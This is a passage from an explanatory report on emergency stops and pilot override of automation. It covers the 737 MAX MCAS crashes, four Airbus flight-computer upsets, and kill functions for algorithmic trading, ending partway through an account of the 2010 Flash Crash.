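| 22 s | MCAS acts again, and the captain interrupts it and trims for nine seconds | Back to 2.3° |
| 38 s | The crew use the cutout switches | 2.3° |
| 43 s | MCAS sends a third command, but nothing moves | 2.3° |
| 1 min 49 s | The first officer tries the hand wheel and finds it "not working" | 2.3° |
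| 3 min 11 s | The motor has power again, and a pilot presses the trim switch twice, briefly | 2.3° |
| 3 min 21 s | MCAS acts for five seconds | 1.0° |
| 3 min 44 s | The recording ends | |

The first officer had only 361 hours of flying experience, but he suggested the cutout switches less than 40 seconds after MCAS first acted. The switches worked, but they left the stabilizer more than two degrees below its position before MCAS acted, and the pilots had to pull with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kilograms) for the next two and a half minutes.

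Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* explains why the hand wheel did not solve this problem as it should have. Pulling on the column loads the elevators, which puts force on the stabilizer and makes the wheel harder to turn. Higher airspeed adds to the load. Boeing calculated that the first officer needed to apply 42 to 53 pounds of force to the wheel. The forum post *Ethiopian interim report on Max 737* cites a test on a rig that could reproduce only 1.5 degrees of mistrim, compared with 2.5 on the flight. Even at 1.5 degrees, nobody could turn the wheel with one hand, and turning it with both was awkward.

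The pilots also left the engines at take-off power. By the end of this phase the aircraft was flying at 367 knots, compared with 332 when they used the switches. Air loads grow with the square of speed, so they were about 22 per cent higher for the same tail position.

The flight recorder does not store the position of the cutout switches. Investigators inferred that someone had restored the power from a recorded pilot trim command, which registers only when both switches are on. The voice recorder had also picked up the captain saying "Put them up" and a click. Nobody gave a reason, but the pilots were struggling to hold the nose up and had just found that the trim wheel would not turn, so they were very probably trying to get the motor working again.

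With power to the motor restored, the pilots pressed the trim switch only briefly. The motor would have needed about 12 seconds at its usual speed to return the stabilizer to 4.6 degrees, though it might not have kept to that speed under such a load. MCAS could not act while a pilot held the switch, and the crew could have cut the power again once the stabilizer was back. Five seconds after the last short press, MCAS moved the stabilizer too far for the pilots to counter. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Interim Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-8 (MAX) Registered ET-AVJ* (2020) puts their final pull at up to 180 pounds. The final report gives 180 in one place and 110 in another.

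### Why a working stop was hard to use

The pilots had several ways to hold MCAS back, and each had a drawback.

| Pilot's action | Effect on MCAS | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling the column | None | The force needed grows with every uncorrected movement |
| Pressing the trim switch | Stops it and moves the stabilizer back | MCAS acts again five seconds after release |
| Extending the flaps | Keeps it off | Pilots did not know this, and can extend flaps only at lower speeds |
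| Engaging the autopilot | Keeps it off | The false readings disrupted the autopilot on Flight 302 |
| Using the cutout switches | Cuts it off from the motor | The pilots lose powered trim too |

Any pilot pulls back on the control column when the nose drops. On earlier 737s, this triggered a switch that stopped the motor from trimming nose-down. Boeing disabled that protection while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to push the nose down when a pilot might be pulling it up. The change made sense for a real approach to a stall, but when a false reading activated MCAS, pilots had lost the only way to stop the motor that they used by instinct.

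The cutout switches were part of the procedure for a runaway stabilizer, so pilots had to diagnose a runaway before they would know to use them. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a runaway by its continuous movement. But MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts, and pilots interrupted it each time they pressed the trim switch, so their own corrections made the movement look less like a runaway. A moving trim wheel was not alarming in itself, because another function, which helps to hold the aircraft's speed, also turns the wheels during an ordinary climb. The stick shaker and the disagreeing instruments pointed to different checklists.

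Boeing had left MCAS out of the manuals, so Lion Air's pilots could not have looked it up. The Ethiopian pilots were better informed, because on 7 November 2018 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered a change to the flight manual that described the symptoms and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. But Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that regulators required written instructions but no formal training.

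Under ISO's standard for emergency stops, nobody should have to weigh the consequences before pressing the button. The cutout switches fell far short of this because, to use them well, a pilot had to recognise the fault, trim the aircraft back into balance first, and keep the speed low enough to turn the trim wheel by hand. A separate switch that disconnected only the automation would have let pilots keep powered trim, so the order of these steps would have mattered much less.

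### The pilot in Boeing's safety assessment

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. It rated the hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", because it expected pilots to notice quickly and respond correctly. AirInsight (2019) quotes KNKT's finding that Boeing assumed a correct response within three seconds. Boeing expected the pilot to hold the nose up with the column, then use trim to relieve the force on it, without needing the cutout switches.

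Because the hazard was rated "major", it did not require the detailed failure analysis that could have exposed the dependence on one sensor. Boeing discussed using more than one sensor but decided that the rating made this unnecessary. An optimistic assumption about pilots therefore justified a design that depended heavily on them. KNKT also found that Boeing had not submitted the required documents on the change that strengthened MCAS, so the FAA's specialists may not have known about the change.

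In three seconds MCAS moves the stabilizer only 0.8 degrees. On the two accident flights, the pilots first used the trim switch about 11 and 14 seconds after the first movement began, when MCAS had already completed that movement. Until then they had been pulling on the column, as Boeing expected, so KNKT considered the delay in trimming understandable.

Boeing had tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator, but it only moved the stabilizer and did not simulate a failed sensor. The pilots saw the nose drop and the trim wheel turn, but they did not have to deal with a stick shaker or disagreeing instruments. Investigators disagree about how far the stabilizer moved. The NTSB describes the test as covering the full movement that MCAS could command, whereas KNKT found that no test had let the stabilizer reach the 2.5-degree limit.

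The NTSB did not accuse Boeing of breaking the rules. Boeing's assumptions followed FAA guidance, which is why the NTSB addressed all seven of its recommendations to the FAA and looked well beyond the MAX:

- Boeing should reassess the MAX with all the alerts that a failure can set off, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. Makers of other airliners certified in the United States should do the same, and the FAA should notify foreign regulators.
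- The FAA should develop tested methods for checking assumptions about how pilots respond, and write them into its rules.
- It should also set standards for systems that tell pilots which action comes first when many alerts go off together, and then require them on airliners.

The last of these would have helped most in the two cockpits, but it is the hardest because a system that ranks alerts can itself misjudge the cause. Testing with realistic alerts is cheaper and avoids that risk. Shepardson (2019) quotes Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House transportation committee, as saying that a trained pilot should be able to fly an airliner safely "on his or her worst day", but few test pilots in a simulator are flying under those conditions.

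### Crew, maintenance or design

KNKT named nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air 610 accident, including the aircraft's design, the badly calibrated sensor, the missing record of the previous flight's problems and the crew's poor coordination. One of its investigators said the accident might not have happened if any one of the nine had been absent. Instructors had already noted some of the crew's weaknesses in training records, including the first officer's difficulty controlling the aircraft by hand and the captain's need for better teamwork.

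Investigators disagreed much more sharply about Ethiopian 302. The Ethiopian bureau named MCAS as the only probable cause. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* lists the bureau's contributing factors, which include Boeing's failure to provide procedures for MCAS and to answer the airline's safety questions. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, accepted that MCAS played a role but argued that the crew had contributed too. It pointed out that the captain kept trying to engage the autopilot when the stall warning called for leaving it off, that he trimmed too little after the first MCAS activation, and that nobody reduced power. The NTSB went further and argued that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures.

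The NTSB and the Ethiopian bureau also disagree about why the sensor failed. The NTSB concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane. According to the BEA, wind tunnel tests and an analysis by the sensor's manufacturer left no other explanation. The Ethiopian bureau lists electrical and flight-control faults from the aircraft's first months in service and notes that a bird could not have caused them, but this doesn't show that those faults caused the sensor to fail.

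Both sides have a stake in the dispute. The NTSB represented the United States, where Boeing designed the aircraft, and the Ethiopian bureau answers to the government that owns the airline. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* reports that the American and French agencies published their comments themselves after the Ethiopian bureau left them out of its report.

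Flight recorder data support the main criticisms of the Ethiopian crew. Engine power stayed at the take-off setting, and the pilots switched the trim motor back on against the FAA's instruction. AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance* contrasts this with the airline's statement that its pilots had followed the guidance. As the NTSB also points out, Boeing had sent information about MCAS to every operator four months before the crash. But that did not ensure that pilots absorbed it, and the BEA criticised the airline for distributing it through an electronic document system that could not show whether pilots had understood it.

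The design was still unacceptable. The NTSB found that none of the three crews, including the one that landed safely, responded as Boeing had assumed, though three flights are a small sample. The cause of the sensor failure matters even less to the design, because vanes that stick out into the airflow will sometimes break, and one broken vane should not be enough to make the automation take control of the tail.

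### Limiting the automation's authority

Regulators grounded the fleet after the second crash, and Boeing changed MCAS before the aircraft returned to service. The revised software compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree by more than a small amount. The sensors differed by about 21 degrees on the first accident flight and 59 degrees on the second, so the revised software would have disabled MCAS on both flights before the pilots retracted the flaps.

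Boeing also limited MCAS to one activation each time the angle of attack rises too high. Pressing the trim switch no longer sets off another cycle, so even a partial correction helps. The total movement is now limited too, so MCAS can never move the stabilizer so far that a pilot can't hold the nose up with the column alone.

That last change, the limit on total authority, is the most useful for other systems because it protects the pilots even if the software fails in a way that nobody foresaw. The sensor comparison catches only one known fault. With the limit in place, pilots can counteract the software while they work out what is wrong, instead of having to diagnose an emergency in seconds.

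According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the board that reviewed the changes accepted Boeing's revised safety assessment of the new design in its August 2020 version. The board also made Boeing explain an error in the analysis of a runaway stabilizer at low altitude, which involved a monitor for automatic trim.

Some automatic protections exist because pilots make mistakes, and a protection with so little authority that a pilot can always overpower it will not save one who is pulling the wrong way. This drawback was small for MCAS, which only improved the aircraft's handling in a part of flight that airliners seldom enter. For the same reason, Boeing could let MCAS switch itself off when its two sensors disagree. Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong but not which one, so the safe response is to use neither, and the MAX can fly without MCAS. Switching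 the automation off is a much bigger step on aircraft whose computers process every movement of the controls.

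## Disconnecting a faulty flight computer: four other aircraft cases

On a 737 the control column moves the elevators through cables and hydraulics, so a pilot who cuts off MCAS can still fly the plane. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers read the position of the pilot's controls and calculate how far to move the elevators. If one of these computers issues a wrong command, the crew can't just switch them all off, because that would leave them only the rudder and the trim wheel.

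All four cases in the table involved Airbus aircraft. China Airlines 140 used an older model with a conventional autopilot, and the other three flights used fly-by-wire aircraft.

| Flight | Altitude lost | People hurt | What ended it | Main change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Airlines 140 (A300, 1994) | All of it, after a stall at about 1,730 ft | 264 killed | Nothing | A firm push on the column disconnects the autopilot |
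| Qantas 72 (A330, 2008) | 650 ft, then 400 ft | At least 119 injured | The false command lapsed within two seconds | A redesigned data filter |
| Lufthansa 1829 (A321, 2014) | 4,000 ft | None | Pulling the stick fully back, then switching off a data source | An emergency procedure and new sensors |
| JetBlue 1230 (A320, 2025) | 100 ft | 22 slightly injured | The autopilot corrected it | A return to earlier software |

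The altitude an aircraft loses is a poor guide to the harm done. Lufthansa's aircraft descended for over a minute and nobody was hurt, while JetBlue's dropped only 100 feet, but abruptly enough to injure people.

### China Airlines 140: pushing against the autopilot

On 26 April 1994 the first officer of an Airbus A300 was flying an approach to Nagoya, Japan, by hand. At about 1,000 feet he accidentally triggered the go lever, a switch on the throttles that starts a go-around. Thrust increased and the aircraft levelled off above its approach path. The captain told him to cancel the go-around and return to the path. While trying to do so, the first officer engaged the autopilot, which also went into go-around mode. He was now pushing the nose down while the autopilot was commanding a climb.

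The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a study of the accident, explains why the first officer's push did not disconnect the autopilot. In most modes, a force of 15 kilograms (33 pounds) on the column would have disconnected it, but in the landing and go-around modes no amount of force would. He could overpower the autopilot's control of the elevators, but the autopilot still controlled the stabilizer and trimmed it nose-up to counter his push. The stabilizer moved from 5.3 degrees nose-up to its limit of about 12.3 degrees. Because it has roughly three times the area of the elevators, the harder he pushed, the closer he came to losing control of the aircraft. The trim switches on the column did nothing while the autopilot was engaged.

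The crew disconnected the autopilot at about 700 feet, but this left the stabilizer where it was, just as the cutout switches did on Ethiopian 302. The aircraft had slowed, and an automatic stall protection called alpha floor increased the thrust. Because the engines were mounted under the wings, the added thrust pushed the nose up further. The captain, unaware of the stabilizer's position, took over just above 500 feet and could not get the nose down. He tried to go around, which added more thrust. The nose rose to about 53 degrees, the aircraft stalled, and 264 of the 271 people on board died.

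A crew could recover from this condition if they knew what it was. In 1989, the captain of another A300 triggered the go lever near Helsinki and pushed against the autopilot in the same way. His aircraft pitched up to more than 35 degrees and slowed to 94 knots before he turned the trim wheel by hand and regained control. The Nagoya crew had little indication that the stabilizer was moving. The stabilizer movement warning did not sound with the autopilot engaged, and the position indicators were outside the pilots' forward view in a dark cockpit.

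Airbus knew about the hazard, and the flight manual warned that pushing against the autopilot in these two modes could put the aircraft dangerously out of trim. After three earlier incidents, Airbus offered a modification in June 1993 that let a pilot disconnect the autopilot with 15 kilograms of force during a go-around above 400 feet. The first officer's struggle took place entirely above that height, so the modification would very probably have prevented the accident. But Airbus classed it as "recommended", and China Airlines put it off until the computers next needed repair. After the crash, the French authorities required the change within 24 months and the FAA within 60 months.

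The Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996) lists twelve causal factors, many of them crew errors, but its recommendations go well beyond training. The commission argued that people think less clearly in an emergency, that routine training can only partly prevent this, and that Airbus should therefore review the design with stressed pilots in mind. The accident supports this argument, since the correct instruction was already in the manual.

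### Qantas 72: a false reading that passed the filter

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet. It had three air data inertial reference units, which supply the flight computers with speed, altitude, angle of attack and other measurements. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, one unit began to send brief false values, or spikes. It was probably attaching the value of one measurement to the label of another. Some spikes gave an angle of attack above 50 degrees.

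The flight computers had a filter for such errors. They compared the three units' readings and stopped using any unit that differed from the others for more than a second. If the difference did not last that long, they ignored the current readings and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then went back to live data. This handled single spikes and most series of spikes. But if a second spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ran out, the computers accepted it as real. This happened two minutes after the fault began, and the computers pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not occurring.

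The command lasted less than two seconds, but FlightGlobal reports that it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts unfastened. A second, milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later.

The captain pulled back on his sidestick, the joystick used in place of a control column, and reported that at first it had no effect. The crew had no switch for turning off the stall protection alone. They could have disabled it indirectly by switching off data sources, but the faulty unit had not marked its data as invalid, and nobody could have diagnosed the fault in two seconds. They also could not clear the stream of fault messages, and false stall and overspeed warnings kept sounding. After the second pitch-down, the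 computers switched to a more basic mode without the protection, and the crew landed at Learmonth, in Western Australia.

Airbus told crews to switch off a unit that failed in this way, and later redesigned the filter. In December 2008 the same fault occurred on another Qantas A330. Its crew followed the new procedure, and the aircraft did not pitch down. This outcome is weak evidence that the procedure works, because the same fault had occurred once before without a pitch-down. The redesigned filter is the better remedy because it does not require the crew to act.

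Investigators never found what triggered the spikes. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* reports that they considered a nearby naval radio station, which many people had suspected, and judged it unlikely. Airbus could fix the filter without knowing the cause, because the filter has to handle bad data from any source.

### Lufthansa 1829: two wrong sensors against one

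On 5 November 2014 an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board was climbing out of Bilbao, Spain. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators, two of the aircraft's three angle-of-attack sensors froze in place at about 4.5 degrees. This did no immediate harm, because that angle was normal at the time. But stall protection activates at a lower angle as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound. As the A321 climbed and accelerated, the threshold fell to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen reading.

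The co-pilot noticed something odd in the speed display and disconnected the autopilot. This is normally a sensible precaution, but it started the dive because the protection acts at a lower threshold when the autopilot is off. The nose dropped, and the co-pilot pulled the stick as far as three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. About 45 seconds after the autopilot came off, the captain took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled out at around 27,000 feet.

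The aircraft responded so weakly because the stall protection changes what the stick does. Once active, it makes the stick's position demand an angle of attack. If the demand rises evenly as the pilot pulls, then:

**angle demanded = lower limit + (share of full pull × (upper limit − lower limit))**

When the autopilot disconnected, the limits were 4.2 and 5.8 degrees. With the stick released, the computers aimed for 4.2 degrees, so they lowered the nose to reduce the angle of attack from 4.5. The nose would have stopped dropping once a working sensor showed a lower angle, but this reading was frozen, so it would keep dropping. In theory, pulling the stick back about a fifth of its travel would have matched the frozen reading. But the dive increased the aircraft's speed, which lowered both limits, and the captain later needed about two-thirds of full travel just to stay level. Airbus afterwards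 warned that in such a case even a full pull might not stop the descent.

The third sensor was working, but the computers rejected it because they discarded any reading too far from the average of all three. For example, if the true angle is 1.5 degrees and the two frozen sensors read 4.5, the average is 3.5. The correct reading is then 2 degrees from the average, while each frozen one is only 1 degree from it. When two sensors are stuck at the same value, the correct one is always twice as far from the average as they are. This kind of comparison works well against a single fault, but not when a shared cause such as ice affects more than one sensor.

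The crew found no procedure for their situation, so they exchanged text messages with Lufthansa's technicians while the captain held the stick back. The aircraft's fault display had flagged the third sensor, and the technicians first suggested switching off its data unit if necessary. That made no difference, because the computers had already rejected it. The technicians then worked out that the first two sensors might have frozen. At 8:59, about 54 minutes after levelling out, the crew switched off the second unit. This left the computers with only one accepted source, so they switched to a mode called Alternate Law, which has fewer protections. The stall protection stopped, the captain could release the stick, and the autopilot worked again. The aircraft landed safely 50 minutes later.

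A month after the flight, Airbus published a procedure for crews to switch off two of the three data units if this happened, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made it mandatory the next day. Crews following the procedure do not have to work out which sensors are wrong, which had taken most of an hour on that flight. The US Department of Transportation later published a rule requiring airlines to replace certain angle-of-attack sensors and test the heating of others.

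### JetBlue 1230: a fix before the cause is known

On 30 October 2025 an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost about 100 feet of altitude, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, reproduced in NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025). Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

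The autopilot stayed engaged throughout. According to the BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and it probably happened while control was switching between the two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs). These computers move the elevators and the ailerons, the wing panels that make an aircraft roll. JetBlue identified the second ELAC as the cause in a fault report quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*. Disconnecting the autopilot would have been right at Nagoya, but here it would have removed the system that was correcting the pitch-down.

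Four weeks later, Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) told airlines that one version of the ELAC, running software called L104, was vulnerable to solar flares. In the worst case, a false elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to go back to the previous software before the next flight, which took about three working hours. EASA and the FAA made this compulsory the same day. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reported that operators of about 6,000 aircraft had to act over one weekend. Soon afterwards, Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported that fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting for the change.

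Going back to old software is not always safe, since Knight Capital made its losses worse by removing new code. Airbus had a stronger case for going back because it had established that the earlier ELAC software did not have the weakness. The drawback was losing whatever L104 had added, which AeroMorning reports Airbus had developed to reduce the risk of losing control in flight.

The cause is still not established. Airbus suspects that a high-energy particle flipped a bit in the computer's memory, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Slashdot's *Was the Airbus A320 Recall Caused By Cosmic Rays?* quotes a report that solar radiation that day was unremarkable, but a particle from outside the solar system could have had the same effect. Daniels (2026), a safety-software engineer, explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that such bit flips are probably common at cruising altitude,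 and that aircraft systems normally survive them by having several channels do the same calculation and vote, or by storing several copies of important data. Daniels suspects that L104 contained a new function that the other channels did not check, but calls this a guess.

The official findings are just as cautious. The NTSB's preliminary account calls the design of the ELAC software a "possible contributing factor", and the agency's investigation was still open when Daniels wrote in May 2026. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, also calls the ELAC malfunction only a possible factor. It keeps the ban on L104, allows other approved computers as replacements, and clarifies the changes airlines must make to their flight manuals.

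### Limits that pilots can exceed, and limits they cannot

Aircraft designers disagree about whether a pilot should be able to overpower a protection. On Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, starting with the 777, the column becomes harder to pull as the aircraft nears a stall, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can go past the limit. On Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners, starting with the A320, the computers in their normal mode do not let the pilot exceed set limits on angle of attack, bank and structural load.

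The best argument for limits that pilots cannot exceed is that frightened pilots sometimes do the opposite of what they should. In 2009 the captain of Colgan Air 3407, a turboprop approaching Buffalo, New York, responded to a stall warning by pulling back on the control column. A device correctly pushed the column forward to lower the nose, but the captain overpowered it. The aircraft stalled and 50 people died. With a hard limit, a pilot avoiding a hillside can pull the stick fully back and get close to the steepest climb the wing can give, without having to judge where the stall begins. ISO's standard for emergency stops also aims to let people act without having to make such a judgment.

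Accidents after the protection has failed also suggest that it is useful. Later in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France 447, an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and the computers left their normal mode, which removed the stall protection. The BEA's *Final Report* (2012) describes how the pilot flying then pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. With the protection working, that pull should not have caused a stall.

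On the other hand, designers cannot foresee every fault, and a pilot who can overpower the computer can do so without first finding out what is wrong with it. Lufthansa's captain was already pulling against the protection, and with a little less margin he could have stopped the descent only by guessing which units to switch off. A pilot may also have a good reason to exceed a limit. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell out of control over the Pacific, and its crew pulled out of the dive at about 5 g, twice what an Airbus's normal mode allows. The manoeuvre damaged the tail, but everyone survived. Supporters of hard limits can reply that limits on bank and angle of attack might have kept the 747 out of that dive.

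Overpowering the automation is of limited use if it keeps counteracting the pilot's inputs. In 1993 the automation on an Air France Boeing 747 landing in Tahiti began a go-around that the pilot did not want. According to the FAA study, he held the throttles back by hand and landed, but then one slipped from his grip and its engine went to full forward thrust. The aircraft ran off the runway into a lagoon, with four minor injuries.

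Nagoya is therefore weak evidence against letting pilots overpower the automation. The A300 let the pilot overpower the automation on the elevators but not on the stabilizer, and the modification that Airbus had already designed gave the pilot more authority. An override should end the automation's action, or at least stop the automation from building up an opposing action. The 737 MAX had the same defect, although Boeing is usually associated with giving pilots final authority.

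Qantas 72 and Lufthansa 1829 are evidence against hard limits, because in both cases a protection acted on false data and the pilots could not simply overpower it. But nobody died on either flight. flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72* quotes the investigators' finding that the filter's flaw had caused a pitch-down only once in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. A fair comparison would also need the number of stalls the protection prevented in those hours, which no one knows. JetBlue 1230 has little bearing on the choice, since a computer that moves the elevators can fail under either approach.

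The quality of the sensor data may matter more than the choice of philosophy. In November 2008, a crew were checking the low-speed protection of an Airbus A320 near Perpignan, France. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, two of the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors had frozen because water had entered them during a rinse three days earlier. The crew were relying on the protection, but it did not activate, and all seven people on board died. On the Lufthansa flight, the same fault triggered the protection when it was not needed.

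One possible compromise is to keep the hard limits but add a single switch that removes them. Such a switch would have spared the Lufthansa crew nearly an hour of holding the stick back. On the Qantas flight, it could not have prevented the first pitch-down but might have prevented the second. But a pilot who wrongly believes the protection is faulty could use the switch just before a real stall, so designers would have to weigh that risk against the rare cases in which the switch would help.

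## Cancelling orders already sent and halting a market

When a pilot disconnects an autopilot, its commands stop, but the stabilizer stays where the autopilot left it. Similarly, when a trading program's owner switches it off, the orders it has already sent remain on the computers of exchanges and other firms, which will still carry them out.

### Where the orders are

Many orders do not trade at once. If a program offers to buy a share at $50 and nobody will sell for less than $51, the order stays at the exchange until a seller accepts the price or the order expires, which can take weeks. Other orders are still on their way to an exchange. A fund manager may send a large order to a broker, whose software splits it up and sends the pieces to several exchanges over the day. The fund manager's own off switch does not cancel those pieces. Completed trades are contracts with someone else, so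 the firm usually has to keep what it bought or resell it.

Cutting a firm's connection to an exchange can make matters worse, because the firm then has no way to send cancellations. Many exchanges offer to cancel a firm's orders when its connection drops. This service often leaves out orders meant to last longer than a day, and it does nothing while a faulty program stays connected.

Resting orders also tend to trade at a bad time for the firm. An order to buy at $50 trades when the price falls to $50 and stays unfilled when the price rises, so a firm that forgets its buy orders mostly buys in a falling market.

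### What a kill function has to do

Article 12 of the European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders at every trading venue they use. This includes orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order.

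The article deals only with cancelling. A full stop takes four steps, and their order matters:

1. Block new orders. A program that is still running may treat its cancelled orders as a gap and replace them. The block should sit outside the program, at the gateway to the exchanges, because a faulty program may not obey a command to stop.
2. Cancel the resting orders at every exchange and broker. This requires a list of live orders that does not depend on the faulty program.
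3. Confirm each cancellation. The exchange may reply that the order has gone or that it has already traded, or it may not reply at all. Until it confirms, the firm should treat the order as live.
4. Manage the position left over. Knight Capital still had billions of dollars of unwanted shares after its router stopped, and a kill function would not have sold them.

Firms asked ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, whether they needed a single kill button. *Kill functionality* (2017) says they can combine several switches and written procedures, provided that a single decision is enough to withdraw all their orders, or any subset, immediately. If a firm uses one button for everything, ESMA wants gradual procedures around it to limit disorder in the market.

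Being able to cancel only some orders is important because cancelling everything can do harm. A firm that sells options often buys shares to offset the risk, and it loses that protection if it cancels the share orders too. When a very active firm withdraws all its quotes, other traders have fewer people to trade with. But a firm can cancel selectively only if it knows which program sent which order. Britain's FCA found that most of the ten trading firms it reviewed kept complete inventories of their algorithms, though some did not list who was approved to operate each one. It published no findings on whether the firms' kill functions worked.

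Under ESMA's 2026 guidance, a firm that rents an algorithm from another company must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent or help. ESMA also suggests retesting an algorithm after any change to its kill switch. Someone independent of the trader must monitor the trading in real time, and the head of the trader's desk does not count as independent.

Exchanges provide a second safeguard. A companion regulation, reproduced by Better Regulation, requires them to be able to suspend a member's access and to cancel its orders, including at the member's own request. According to the FCA Handbook's *Prevention of disorderly trading conditions*, they must also be able to cancel mistaken duplicate orders, and completed trades if the exchange's own systems malfunctioned.

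After Knight's loss, a New York Stock Exchange executive proposed a switch that would cut off any broker whose trading volume passed a set threshold (Flanagan, 2012, *SEC Addresses Market Technology After Knight Debacle*). The switch would work even if the broker's systems had failed completely. But each exchange sees only its own share of the trading, so a broker active on a dozen exchanges could do great damage while staying under the threshold at every one.

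### An example of orders left live

Suppose a program has mistakenly bought 60,000 shares at $50 each by the time its owner switches it off. Its orders to buy another 140,000 at the same price are still live in four places.

| Where the orders are | Shares still to buy | What happens to the cancellation | Shares bought after the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange A | 40,000 | Works at once | 0 |
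| Exchange B | 30,000 | Arrives after a third of the order has traded | 10,000 |
| Exchange C | 20,000 | Never arrives, because the connection is down | 20,000 |
| A broker's software | 50,000 | Stops the rest, but some pieces have already traded | 15,000 |

The firm now owns 105,000 shares. If the price falls to $47 before it can sell them, it loses $315,000, of which $135,000 comes from shares it bought after the stop.

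Until the confirmations arrive, the firm knows only that it owns between 60,000 and 200,000 shares. Suppose it actually owns 105,000. If it assumes that every cancellation worked and sells 60,000, it will still have 45,000 that it does not know about. If it assumes that none worked and sells 200,000, it will owe 95,000 shares and lose money if the price recovers. Its best first move is probably to sell the 60,000 it certainly owns while it tries to get the missing confirmations.

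### Mizuho's order for J-Com shares

On 8 December 2005 the Japanese broker Mizuho Securities meant to sell one share of J-Com, a staffing company making its stock market debut, for ¥610,000. A trader instead entered an order to sell 610,000 shares for ¥1 each. That was more shares than the company had, as Euromoney's *Japan* points out, and about 42 times its total of 14,500.

Mizuho noticed almost immediately and sent several cancellation requests. Finextra reports that the Tokyo Stock Exchange did not process them because of a defect in its trading system. With its order still live, Mizuho began buying the shares back, according to The Japan Times (2009). The exchange's daily price limit had kept the shares from trading below ¥572,000. But Mizuho could not buy back or deliver shares that did not exist, so it had to pay ¥912,000 for each one it still owed, and it lost more than ¥40 billion.

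Mizuho sued the exchange for ¥41.5 billion, and in 2009 the Tokyo District Court awarded it about ¥10.7 billion. The court counted only the losses incurred after the exchange should have suspended trading in J-Com. It held the exchange responsible for 70 per cent of those losses and Mizuho for the rest. The exchange paid ¥13.2 billion two weeks later, including charges for delay, according to its notice on Mondo Visione (2013).

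The High Court upheld the award in 2013. The Japan Times (2013) quotes the presiding judge as blaming the exchange for "failing to suspend overall stock trading promptly". The case ended in September 2015, when the Supreme Court rejected both sides' appeals (Mizuho Securities, *The Conclusion of our lawsuit against Tokyo Stock Exchange, Inc*, 2015).

The exchange was therefore liable for failing to halt trading in the share. Its staff could not make the cancellation work, but they could have halted trading, which would have prevented the order from doing more damage. A cancellation system needs a fallback like this that does not depend on the same software.

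### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

One exchange can decide to suspend trading in a single share, but on 6 May 2010 the trouble spread across most of the American stock market within minutes. CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by staff of the US futures and share regulators, traces it to a single large order, placed when traders were already nervous and the market was down by about 4 per cent.

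At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. They were worth about $4.1 billion. The program took no account of price or time and followed only the volume of trading:

**contracts to sell each minute = 9% × contracts traded in the previous minute**

The idea behind such a rule is that a busy market can absorb more selling, but volume was a poor guide to that on the afternoon of the crash. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. They were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster even though few buyers wanted to keep what they bought. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the same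 company had once taken more than five hours to complete a sale of similar size.

The E-Mini fell by more than 5 per cent in the four and a half minutes to 2:45:27. One second later, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds, because the next trades could have moved the price too far. Buyers came back during the pause, and the price steadied and then rose. The fall ended even though nobody stopped the program, which kept selling until about 2:51 as the price recovered.

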